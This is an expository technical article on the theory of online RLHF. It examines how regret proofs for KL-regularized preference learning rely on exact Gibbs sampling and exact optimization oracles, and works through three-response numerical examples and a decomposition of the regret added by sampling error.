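# Exact sampling and exact optimization assumptions in the theory of online RLHF

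## Online preference learning with a KL penalty, and its optimal policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of its answers. Annotators, or another model in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a numerical reward, and training shifts the language model toward answers with high reward. Online RLHF collects the comparisons during training, using answers the current model has just produced. Most versions also penalize the model in proportion to its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model.

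Learning theorists study online RLHF by proving regret bounds, which limit how much value a learner loses over many rounds because it did not know the reward from the start. Most of these proofs assume that in every round the learner can either draw a response exactly from a certain reward-weighted distribution or exactly solve an optimization problem over policies. Either one takes a great deal of computation in practice. The distribution has a short closed form, but the formula is little help in sampling from it.

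### One round of the protocol

The theory treats online RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit. A bandit is a repeated choice in which the learner sees the outcome only of what it chose. "Contextual" means that some information, here the prompt, arrives before each choice, and "dueling" means that the learner chooses two options and finds out only which one won. The language model is a policy π: for each prompt x it gives a probability distribution π(·|x) over responses y. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. In the setup of Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, which is typical, round t goes as follows:

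1. A prompt x_t arrives from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know.
2. The learner draws one response from its current policy π_t and another from a second policy.
3. An annotator picks the better of the two, and the learner sees only the pick.
4. The learner refits its reward estimate to all the comparisons so far.
5. The learner turns the new estimate into the next policy, π_{t+1}.

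Papers differ on the second policy in step 2. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) describes a general protocol that samples both responses from the current policy, but its own algorithm samples the second from π_ref. The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) also samples the second response from π_ref. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) sometimes chooses the second policy to make the comparison as informative as possible.

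The annotator's pick in step 3 is random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, there is a true reward r(x,y) between 0 and R_max, and

P(y¹ beats y²) = σ(r(x,y¹) − r(x,y²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning. In Step 4, the learner uses maximum likelihood to choose from a class of candidate reward functions. It picks the one that maximizes the sum of log σ(reward of winner − reward of loser) over past comparisons.

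The model's win probabilities depend only on reward differences, so adding a constant to every response's reward for a given prompt doesn't change them. Preference data therefore cannot determine the reward's level, no matter how much is collected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this ambiguity is harmless under a KL penalty, because rewards that differ by a prompt-dependent constant have the same optimal policy.

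The curve σ causes more difficulty, because when one response is far better than the other, the outcome is nearly certain and the learner finds out very little about the size of the gap. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) measures this with a constant κ that grows like e^(2S) when rewards lie between −S and S, and already exceeds 22,000 at S = 5. This exponential relates to how much information a label carries, and it is present even without a KL penalty. It is separate from the exponentials in 1/β below, which relate to how far the optimal policy is from π_ref.

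### The objective and the policy that maximizes it

The learner wants a policy with high KL-regularized value,

J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x,y) − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ],

where KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). The divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if p gives any probability to a response that q never produces. The KL weight β is the price per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give the practical reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps the model where the reward estimate is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

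(Anyone who looks up the formulas should check the symbols first. Xiong and colleagues write η for β. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β, and Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, write β for 1/β.)

To find the maximizer, fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. Define the partition function Z and a candidate policy π* by

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

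Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Rafailov and colleagues built their training method on this rearrangement. Put it into J in place of r. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π*, the Gibbs policy, is the unique maximizer, its value is β log Z, and every other policy falls short by

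J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

With many prompts, both sides become averages over prompts. The maximum is over all conditional distributions, including those a given neural network cannot represent.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove the same identity and start their regret proof from it. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh define loss as its right-hand side. The identity holds exactly for any policy π, however the learner obtained it. The loss is therefore β times a KL divergence whether π differs from π* because the reward estimate is inaccurate or because the learner sampled badly from a good estimate.

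### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, the reference policy nearly always gives the worst one, and β = 0.25.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | exp(r/β) | π_ref·exp(r/β) | Gibbs policy | Gibbs ÷ π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.32 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.26 | 25.9 |

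The fifth column sums to Z ≈ 2.11, and dividing its entries by Z gives the Gibbs policy (the rounded entries add to 1.01). The value of this policy is 0.25·log 2.11 ≈ 0.187, which is its average reward of 0.416 minus a KL penalty of 0.229. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.055 and no penalty, so its value is 0.132 lower. This matches the identity, since KL(π_ref‖π*) ≈ 0.527 and 0.25·0.527 ≈ 0.132.

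Always answering C is worse than keeping the reference policy. It earns a reward of 1 but incurs a KL penalty of 0.25·log 100 ≈ 1.15, for a value of −0.15. A policy that never answers C, and splits its probability between A and B in the Gibbs proportions, loses only 0.075 against the optimum. This loss is small because KL(π‖π*) weights each log-ratio by the learner's own probabilities, so it penalizes giving answers that π* rarely gives much more than leaving out an answer that π* does give. With the arguments reversed, leaving out C would make the divergence infinite.

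Analyses of approximate samplers also use two other measures of distance. Total variation, TV(p,q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. Between π_ref and π* it is about 0.47, and Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds it by 0.51. Small KL therefore implies small total variation, but the converse fails, because a policy that puts a tiny probability on a response π* never gives can have tiny total variation from π* and infinite KL. The chi-squared divergence, χ²(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y)²/q(y) − 1, is more sensitive to large ratios p(y)/q(y) because it squares p(y). Here χ²(π*‖π_ref) is about 7.0, with nearly all of that coming from C, while KL(π*‖π_ref) is 0.92. The chi-squared divergence also bounds KL through KL ≤ log(1 + χ²).

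### Regret and coverage

Regret adds up the value gaps over T rounds:

Reg(T) = Σ_t [J(π*) − J(π_t)] = β Σ_t E_x KL(π_t‖π*).

A learner that stays with π_ref in the example loses 0.132 every round, or 132 over a thousand rounds. Theorists try to prove that the total loss can grow much more slowly. For feedback in the form of scores, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that grows with log T at fixed β, while ordinary bandit bounds grow with √T. Wu and colleagues obtained logarithmic growth for feedback in the form of comparisons. After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, although the size of each bound also depends on the constants multiplying these terms.

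Wang and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, count regret for the first policy only. Research on dueling bandits without a KL term usually measures regret differently. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe the two standard choices: average regret, which counts both options, and weak regret, which counts only the better one. Counting only the first policy lets the learner use the second response purely for information. Xiong and colleagues use this freedom in their algorithm, which has a "main agent" that tries to do well and an "enhancer" that only helps it learn. This convention makes the learner look somewhat better than it is, because half of the responses that annotators read may come from a policy that never improves.

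How far the optimal policy lies from the reference policy is the business of the coverage coefficient,

C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, informally interpret C_cov as the number of responses one must draw from π_ref to get a high reward by chance. By the formula for π*, the ratio π*/π_ref equals exp(r/β)/Z. Rewards are at most R_max, and Z is at least 1 because no reward is negative, so C_cov is at most exp(R_max/β). In the example, C_cov is about 26 and the bound is e⁴ ≈ 55.

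The bound rises very fast as β falls. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, which gives a bound of about 22,000 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The coefficient itself can be far smaller. In the three-response example it is only 94 at β = 0.1, because no policy can produce C more than 100 times as often as π_ref does. For text, the equivalent ceiling is too high to be useful, because any particular long answer has a minute probability under π_ref.

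The penalty keeps the ratio finite. Wu and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate optimal policy stays within a factor of exp(1/β) of π_ref in both directions. Without the penalty, the optimal policy usually puts all its probability on a single response, so the ratio between two candidates can be infinite.

### Other things called "Gibbs" and "sampling"

Drawing from the Gibbs policy means drawing a response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). The name comes from statistical physics, where distributions of this form describe systems at a fixed temperature. Here β corresponds to the temperature.

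The Gibbs sampler of statistics is an algorithm that redraws one coordinate of a vector at a time from that coordinate's distribution given all the others. After many sweeps, the vector approximately follows the desired distribution. One could try it on the Gibbs policy by redrawing single tokens, but the regret analyses are not about this algorithm. Xiong and colleagues' name for their method, "Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback", can be confused with it, but they chose the name because the output policy is a Gibbs distribution.

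In Thompson sampling, the learner keeps a posterior distribution over the true reward function, draws one function from it, and acts as though that function were correct. In the classical version, the learner then plays the best response under the drawn function. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh study a hybrid in which the learner instead samples a response from the drawn function's Gibbs policy.

The word "posterior" can also mislead here. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the Gibbs policy as a posterior over responses, with π_ref as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This posterior takes the reward as known, whereas Thompson sampling uses a posterior over rewards.

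### Too many responses to list

With three responses, a learner can compute the whole table above and sample from its sixth column. A language model's responses are sequences of tokens, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Sampling one response from π_ref and scoring it takes little computation. Z is a sum over all possible responses, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Comparing the probabilities of two given responses under the Gibbs policy doesn't require Z, because it cancels from the ratio. Sampling responses with the right probabilities is the hard part, and how much computation it takes depends on coverage.

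Theorists often set such difficulties aside by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that always returns the correct answer, however much computation that would take. For example, Xiong and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the Gibbs policy of any reward function. Some analyses treat oracle calls as taking no computing time, while others use the number of calls as a proxy for it. Foster and colleagues do the latter, counting calls that each return a single sampled response.

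Earlier research on bandits with very many options often assumed an optimization oracle, which returns the single highest-scoring option. Foster and colleagues note that this is not equivalent in general to an oracle that returns samples, so an efficient method for finding the best response does not necessarily give an efficient way to sample from the Gibbs policy.

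## What the regret proofs assume can be done exactly

### The policy improvement oracle

The oracle that Xiong and colleagues assume, which they call a policy improvement oracle, recurs in several later papers on online RLHF. It takes a reward function r and the reference policy, and for every prompt x it returns

π_r(·|x) = argmax over π in Π of E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x,y) + β log(π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)) ],

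which is the Gibbs policy of r. Xiong and colleagues call the oracle "information-theoretical": their theorems count how many comparisons the learner needs and put no limit on the computing time between comparisons.

Xiong and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, r(x,y) = ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩. They let the set Π in this definition contain exactly the Gibbs policies of such rewards, so the oracle's answer always lies in Π. This is not guaranteed when Π is the set of policies that a neural network can represent.

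The definition also doesn't specify what it means to "compute" a policy. For a language model, it could mean drawing a response with the right probabilities, evaluating the probability of a given response (which requires Z), or finding network weights that allow both. A learner that only has to answer prompts only needs to draw responses. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm also needs averages of the features under the policy.

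The online algorithm follows the protocol described earlier and relies on three exact steps in each round. It fits θ by maximum likelihood, calls an oracle on the fitted reward to get the main policy, and chooses a second policy. The second policy must differ from the main one where the reward is most uncertain, subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the two.

Fitting the reward model exactly poses little difficulty here, because the log-likelihood is concave in θ and standard methods find its maximum. With a neural reward model, the log-likelihood isn't concave, so an exact fit becomes an assumption too. Choosing the second policy is itself a hard optimization problem. When the learner starts with a dataset that already covers the relevant responses, Xiong and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed reference policy as the second one, but their method still needs the oracle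 call.

### Where the proof uses exactness

Let r̂ be the fitted reward, π̂ the policy the learner plays and π any policy to compare it with. Xiong and colleagues' Lemma 1 splits the value gap as

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_x [ E_π(r − r̂) + E_π̂(r̂ − r) + P ], where

P = E_π r̂ − E_π̂ r̂ + β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

This follows from adding and subtracting r̂, and it holds however the learner arrived at π̂. The expectations of r − r̂ and r̂ − r measure errors in the reward estimate. The planning term P is how much better π would be than π̂ if r̂ were the true reward.

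Exactness comes in when they evaluate P. Their Lemma 2 shows that if π̂ is the oracle's answer for r̂, then, averaged over prompts,

P = −β·KL(π‖π̂).

This is the identity J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*) again, with r̂ in the role of the true reward and π̂ in the role of the optimal policy. P is never positive, so an exact planner adds nothing to the loss. Suppose instead that the learner plays some other policy π̃ because its sampler is imperfect. The same identity, used twice, gives

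P = β·KL(π̃‖π̂) − β·KL(π‖π̂),

and the new positive term is a cost that no amount of preference data removes.

In the three-response example, again with β = 0.25, suppose the learner has the rewards of A and B right but estimates C's reward at 0.8 instead of 1. The exact Gibbs policy for this estimate chooses C with probability 0.14, compared with 0.26 under the optimal policy. With π = π*, the reward errors contribute 0.0246 and the planning term contributes −0.0133, so the learner loses 0.0113.

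Xiong and colleagues use Lemma 2 to bound both the main policy's loss and how much worse the second policy can be than the main one. They also use it to show that the optimal policy π* always satisfies the KL limit on the second policy. The proof needs this to replace the unknown π* with the second policy that the algorithm computes. An approximate oracle would therefore disrupt the exploration argument as well as the final regret calculation.

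With exact steps throughout, and comparisons collected in large batches, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of optimal after about

d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the length of θ, and γ is the slope of the curve σ at B, which shrinks exponentially as B grows. The theorem promises that at least one of the policies produced along the way is this good, and the algorithm picks among them with a validation set. With one comparison per round, the regret is of order d√T/γ, again up to logarithmic factors.

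Both bounds contain the negative term −β·KL(π*‖π̂) from Lemma 2, but Xiong and colleagues do not use it to get a faster rate. The rates in ε and T are the same as a learner would get without a KL penalty.

### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can be improved considerably. The main observation is that when the learner plays the exact Gibbs policy for its estimated reward, its loss depends on the square of the error in that estimate.

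A short calculation shows why. Write Δ = r̂ − r for the error, and move from the true reward to the estimate along a straight line, r_s = r + s·Δ, with s going from 0 to 1. Let π_s be the Gibbs policy of r_s. At s = 0 this is the optimal policy and at s = 1 it is the one the learner plays. Differentiating the loss along the way gives

d/ds [ J(π*) − J(π_s) ] = (s/β)·E_x Var_{y∼π_s}(Δ).

The slope is zero at the start because π* maximizes a smooth objective, so a small step away from it barely lowers the objective. The variance is quadratic in Δ, so the loss at s = 1 is too. Zhao and colleagues bound this loss by 1/β times the average of Δ² under one of the Gibbs policies on the path. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the variance, so the learner doesn't need the reward's level here either.

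In the example, underestimating C's reward by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.0113, by 0.1 a loss of 0.0033, and by 0.05 a loss of 0.0009. Halving the error divides the loss by 3.4 the first time and 3.7 the second, and the factor approaches 4 as the error shrinks.

Without a KL penalty, the learner chooses the response that looks best. A small error in the estimates can then make it choose a different one, and the loss can be as large as the error.

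The consequence for regret is simple arithmetic. Statistical errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t observations. If each round's loss is proportional to the error, the total over T rounds is about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T ≈ 2√T. If it is proportional to the squared error, the total is about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T ≈ log T. (Real proofs have to show that errors do shrink this way on the responses that matter, and most of their difficulty lies there.)

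All of this depends on the policy being the Gibbs policy of the estimated reward r̂. The path from r to r̂ ends at π̂, and the calculation does not apply to a policy off that path.

### Two calls to the oracle

Zhao and colleagues turned the quadratic loss into an algorithm that calls the oracle only twice. The learner first collects m comparisons of responses from π_ref, fits a reward, and calls the oracle to get an intermediate policy. It then collects n more comparisons using that policy, refits the reward on all the data, and calls the oracle again for the final answer. There is no exploration bonus. For rewards between 0 and R_max, it is enough to take

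m ≈ (D²/β²)·e^(R_max)·log N and n ≈ (1/(βε))·e^(R_max)·log N,

where N measures the number of distinguishable candidate rewards. D² is a coverage coefficient of a different kind from C_cov. It compares how far two candidate rewards can disagree on any single response with how much they disagree on average under π_ref, after allowing for the constant that comparisons cannot reveal. For linear rewards and a well-chosen π_ref it can be as small as order d, while C_cov can be exponential in 1/β.

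The number of comparisons in the first stage does not depend on ε. With β = 0.1 and D² = 100, and leaving out the factors common to both stages, the first stage takes 10,000 comparisons. The second stage takes that many only when ε falls to 0.001, where 1/ε² is a million.

The first stage is meant to make every reward estimate accurate to within β on every response. Two Gibbs policies whose rewards are that close assign similar probabilities to each response. In the proof, each policy on the path from r to r̂ gives any response at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times the probability that the intermediate policy gives it, so data from the intermediate policy cover everything the final loss depends on. An approximate sampler can break this step, in a way that Lemma 2 does not account for, by rarely or never returning some response that the true intermediate policy would return. The e⁴ bound then no longer holds,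 and the learner gets too little data about that response.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can manage with much less data. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, some problems require at least a constant times log N·min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) samples, whether the feedback is scores or comparisons. The faster rate is therefore a real effect of the penalty, and it disappears when β is as small as ε.

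The regret proofs assume two oracles, one for the Gibbs policy (a "planning oracle") and one that finds the global maximum of the likelihood. According to the accompanying text, rejection sampling and other methods can approximate the planning oracle efficiently, but the theorems contain no term for the approximation error. "Efficiently" seems optimistic, since Xiong and colleagues found that plain rejection sampling rejects nearly every draw at small β, so they proposed splitting it into several steps.

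### Logarithmic regret through optimism

The two-stage method depends on π_ref covering the rewards well. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues removes that condition with an algorithm called KL-UCB, for feedback in the form of scores. In each round it fits a reward by least squares and adds a bonus b(x,y) that is large where past data say little. It then calls the planning oracle on the sum, so that the next policy is

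π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((r̂(x,y) + b(x,y))/β).

The bonus is proportional to an uncertainty measure,

U(x,y) = sup over r₁, r₂ of |r₁(x,y) − r₂(x,y)| / √(λ + Σ_i (r₁(x_i,y_i) − r₂(x_i,y_i))²),

where the sum runs over past data and λ is a small positive constant. It is large if two candidate rewards can agree on everything seen so far and still disagree about this response. Adding up U² over the worst possible sequence of T rounds (counting at most 1 per round) gives a version of the eluder dimension, d_E, which measures how often new data can surprise the learner. For rewards linear in d features it is of order d, up to logarithms.

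The algorithm is optimistic: with high probability, r̂ + b is at least the true reward everywhere. Earlier proofs for optimistic algorithms split the loss much as Lemma 1 does. They used the fact that the policy maximizes the estimated objective only to discard the planning term, and were left with a sum of bonuses, which grows like √T. Zhao and colleagues keep the Gibbs formula and follow the path described above, from the true reward to r̂ + b. Because the error is never negative, its weighted square is largest at the end of the path, under the policy the learner actually plays. That gives

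Reg(T) ≤ (4/β)·Σ_t E_{x, y∼π_t} b(x,y)²,

and hence a regret of order (d_E/β)·log(NT), where N is now the number of candidate reward functions.

Two details make this oracle call harder than Xiong and colleagues'. Evaluating the exponent for a single response already requires a search over pairs of reward functions. And r̂ + b usually lies outside the class of candidate rewards, so the policy may also lie outside the class Π that the first oracle searched. (*Exploratory Preference Optimization* takes another route, training the policy directly on a loss with an exploration term, and so assumes an exact minimizer of that loss instead.)

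*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) obtains a bound similar to KL-UCB's, but learns from comparisons instead of scores. In each round, the learner samples from two Gibbs policies, one for the fitted reward and one that tilts the first policy further toward uncertain responses. The regret includes the exploring policy, unlike in most of this literature. When labels are not private, the bound is of order (d_E/β)·e^(2R_max)·log(NT), with d_E adapted to pairs of responses.

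The paper describes its guarantee as information-theoretic rather than computational, and such algorithms as often intractable for large function classes. It leaves an efficient method with logarithmic regret as an open problem, and for this reason its experiments cover only the offline version.

### The tilted sampling framework

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh make exact sampling part of the problem definition. In each round, the learner chooses a function g_t, draws a response from the exact Gibbs policy of g_t, and observes a noisy score.

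The framework separates statistics from planning. From past data the learner builds a set of plausible reward functions. For each response, this set gives a lowest and a highest plausible reward, and the width w_t is the distance between them. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh then bound regret in terms of widths for three kinds of learner, leaving out a small term for the chance that the set misses the true reward:

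- A learner that uses the highest plausible reward as g_t has expected regret at most Σ w_t, and also at most (1/(2β))·Σ w_t².
- A learner that draws g_t from its posterior over reward functions has regret at most Σ w_t, and also at most (1/β)·Σ w_t², averaged over the prior.
- A learner that uses any g_t between the lowest and highest plausible rewards has expected regret at most (1/(2β))·e^(R_max/β)·Σ w_t². This includes greedy sampling if the fitted reward stays within those limits.

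The sums on the right are expected values over the responses drawn. With standard confidence sets, optimism and posterior sampling both give regret of order min(√(D·T), D/β) up to logarithmic factors, where D measures the complexity of the reward class and is about d² for linear rewards. The two bounds cross at T = D/β², which is around 10,000 rounds for d = 10 and β = 0.1. Before then, the logarithmic bound, D/β, is weaker. The exponential factor for the third kind of learner equals the earlier upper bound on C_cov.

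The same bounds hold with the arguments of the KL divergence reversed, but a sampler that never returned response C would then have infinite loss. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, writing in October 2026, list the assumption of exact Gibbs sampling as a limitation and leave approximation error and computational requirements to future work. Xiong and colleagues did not address the same question almost three years earlier.

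### Faster rates leave less room for sampling error

A better regret bound makes the exact sampling assumption more important, because any sampling error then accounts for a larger share of the total regret. Suppose the learner's sampler loses 0.001 of value in every round, even when the reward estimate is perfect. Over a million rounds this adds up to 1,000, which doubles the total if the statistical regret is √T = 1,000 and makes up nearly all of it if the statistical regret is log T ≈ 14. Constants change these figures, but any fixed loss per round still gives regret proportional to T. To preserve a √T bound, the loss from sampling in round t must fall about as fast as 1/√t, and to preserve a log T bound it must fall about as fast as 1/t.

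The sharper proofs also require more from the oracle. To discard the planning term, the older arguments needed only a policy whose value under r̂ was at least that of the comparison policy, and a policy within some small amount of the maximum would add only that amount to the regret. The path calculation requires the formula for π̂ to hold at every response. KL-UCB's bound also averages b² over the Gibbs policy, which the proof assumes generated the data. If the actual sampler follows a different distribution, the eluder dimension limits the uncertainty on the responses it drew, but the bound requires a limit on the uncertainty for responses the Gibbs policy would have drawn.

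Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh's third bound allows some sampling error. Any policy π̃ that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref is the exact Gibbs policy for the reward β·log(π̃/π_ref). An imperfect sampler is therefore an exact sampler for a slightly wrong reward. The bound still applies if, after adding a suitable constant for each prompt, that reward lies between the lowest and highest plausible values. This condition is strict because it must hold for every response. If those values are 0.01 apart and β = 0.1, the sampler can distort the relative probabilities of responses by roughly 10% at most, and this tolerance shrinks as the learner gathers data. The learner also has to accept a factor of e^(R_max/β) in the bound.

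### The assumptions side by side

The table also includes greedy sampling, which calls the oracle on the fitted reward with no bonus, and the algorithm of Hong and colleagues. The latter is the only algorithm in the table whose guarantee allows any approximation. The true reward can lie outside the candidate class by an amount that the learner knows and adds to its bonus. The policy update is still an exact Gibbs policy, so the guarantee covers errors in modelling the reward but not errors in sampling.

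Guarantees omit constants and some logarithmic factors. "Exact fit" means the global optimum of the fitting problem over the candidate rewards.

| Algorithm | Reward fitting | Gibbs sampling | Exploration optimization | Guarantee | Approximation covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, iterative learning | Exact fit to comparisons | Every round | Second policy that maximizes uncertainty | d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons; regret d√T/γ | None |
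| Zhao and colleagues, two-stage sampling | Exact fit to scores or comparisons | Two policies in total | None | (D²/β² + 1/(βε))·e^(R_max)·log N comparisons | None |
| Zhao and colleagues, KL-UCB | Exact fit to scores | Every round, with the bonus in the exponent | Bonus for every response | Regret (d_E/β)·log(NT) | None |
| Wu and colleagues, optimism with private labels | Exact fit to comparisons | Two policies every round | Bonus for every response | Regret (d_E/β)·e^(2R_max)·log(NT) without privacy | None |
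| Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, optimistic or posterior sampling | Exact confidence set or posterior, from scores | Every round | Highest plausible reward, or a posterior draw | Regret min(√(D·T), D/β) | None; left to future work |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling | Exact fit to comparisons | Every round | None | Regret of order log T | None |
| Wang and colleagues, greedy sampling | Exact fit to scores | Every round | None | Regret (1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(NT) for rewards in [0, 1] | None |
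| Hong and colleagues, optimism with a misspecified reward | Exact fit within an imperfect class | Every round, with the bonus in the exponent | Bonus that includes the known modelling error | Logarithmic regret plus a modelling-error term | Reward class only |

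## How an error in sampling becomes regret

The regret proofs described so far have no term for a slightly inexact sampler. Such a sampler lowers the learner's value on the current prompt because it draws responses from the wrong distribution. It can also make the data less useful, because annotators then label the wrong responses and the reward estimate may stay inaccurate for many rounds. A short calculation gives the lost value exactly, but the harm from less useful data depends on which responses the sampler draws too rarely.

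### The value lost in one round

Let r̂ be the function that the learner passes to its sampler, which is the fitted reward plus any bonus the algorithm uses. Let π̂ be the exact Gibbs policy of r̂, and let π̃ be the distribution that the sampler actually draws from. As before, Δ = r̂ − r is the error in the reward. The following calculation does not come from any of the cited papers.

The loss of any policy is β times its KL divergence to π*, so the learner loses β·KL(π̃‖π*). Split the logarithm inside the divergence:

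log(π̃/π*) = log(π̃/π̂) + log(π̂/π*).

Averaging the first piece under π̃ gives KL(π̃‖π̂). The second piece would give KL(π̂‖π*) if the average were under π̂, so add and subtract that average. By the Gibbs formula, β·log(π̂/π*) equals Δ plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant drops out of the difference between the two averages. The result is

J(π*) − J(π̃) = β·KL(π̂‖π*) + β·KL(π̃‖π̂) + (E_π̃ − E_π̂)[Δ].

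The terms on the right are the exact-oracle gap (what a perfect sampler would lose because r̂ is wrong), the sampler error (what the sampler would lose if r̂ were right) and a cross term that appears only when both r̂ and the sampler are wrong.

In the earlier three-response example, β = 0.25 and C's reward is underestimated at 0.8. If the sampler fails one time in ten and then returns a draw from π_ref, it gives C with probability 0.123, compared with 0.136 under the exact Gibbs policy. The exact-oracle gap is 0.0113, the sampler error 0.0008 and the cross term 0.0025, for a total loss of 0.0146. The cross term is three times the sampler error because both mistakes make C too rare. If the learner had overestimated C's reward, the cross term would have been negative, and the sampler's failures would have partly offset the bad estimate.

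No one can count on such luck, so a proof needs an upper bound. Since π̃/π̂ − 1 averages to zero under π̂, one can subtract the mean of Δ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(E_π̃ − E_π̂)[Δ] = E_π̂[ (π̃/π̂ − 1)·(Δ − E_π̂Δ) ] ≤ √( χ²(π̃‖π̂)·Var_π̂(Δ) ).

In the example, the bound is 0.0055, about twice the true value. It also shows that the cross term is never of higher order than the other terms, because √(χ²·Var) is at most half of β·χ² + Var/β.

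*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) has a term of the same form in its bound for policies trained on data that another policy collected. In that bound, the two distributions are Gibbs policies for rewards that differ by at most β/n, so the term is of order β/n and can be absorbed into the statistical error. With a practical sampler, the term is not guaranteed to be this small.

### Adding up the rounds

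Write χ²_t for the chi-squared divergence in round t and V_t for the variance of Δ under that round's exact Gibbs policy. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz, this time across rounds, gives

Σ (cross terms) ≤ √( Σ χ²_t · Σ V_t ).

For optimistic algorithms such as KL-UCB, the squared-uncertainty argument limits Σ V_t to order d_E·log(NT), provided that the data are good enough (more on this below). Let S be the sum of χ²_t over all rounds. KL is never larger than χ², so the sampler adds at most

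β·S + √( S·d_E·log(NT) )

to the regret. If S grows like log T, for instance because χ²_t falls like 1/t, both terms are logarithmic and so is the total. If S grows like √T, the total is of order √T.

If the error is the same in every round, S is proportional to T. The cross terms then add up to only about √T, and the linear growth comes entirely from the sampler error. In the example, with a perfect reward estimate and a sampler that fails one time in ten, the learner loses 0.00115 per round, or about 1,150 over a million rounds.

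### A sampler that sometimes fails

This kind of failure is worth a closer look because real algorithms have it. A rejection sampler draws responses from π_ref and accepts each with a probability that depends on its reward. It has a limited budget and may accept nothing. The sampler that Foster and colleagues use then returns a fresh reference draw, while the one in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) returns the first response it drew. If the accepted responses follow the right distribution and the sampler fails with probability δ, the learner plays

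π̃ = (1−δ)·π̂ + δ·π_ref.

KL divergence is convex, so the loss of this mixture is at most the same mixture of the losses:

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ (1−δ)·[J(π*) − J(π̂)] + δ·[J(π*) − J(π_ref)].

The second bracket is at most R_max, because no policy has a value above R_max and π_ref has a value of at least zero. Failures therefore add at most δ·R_max per round, however small β is. Over T rounds, they add at most R_max·(1 + log T) if the failure probability δ is 1/t in round t, at most 2R_max·√T if it is 1/√t, and at most R_max if it is 1/T in every round.

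This bound is very pessimistic when δ is small. Since π̃/π̂ − 1 = δ·(π_ref/π̂ − 1), the chi-squared error is

χ²(π̃‖π̂) = δ²·χ²(π_ref‖π̂),

so halving δ divides the error by four. At fixed β, a failure probability of 1/√t is then already enough for logarithmic regret. The constant can be a problem, though. χ²(π_ref‖π̂) is 0.65 in the example, but it can be as large as e^(R_max/β)/4, which is about 5,500 for β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1.

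The two bounds differ greatly in practice. With an exact reward estimate and δ = 0.001, the convexity bound on the example learner's total loss over a million rounds is 132, while the actual loss is about 0.12. Regret still grows linearly in T, but so slowly that it would become noticeable only over a very long run.

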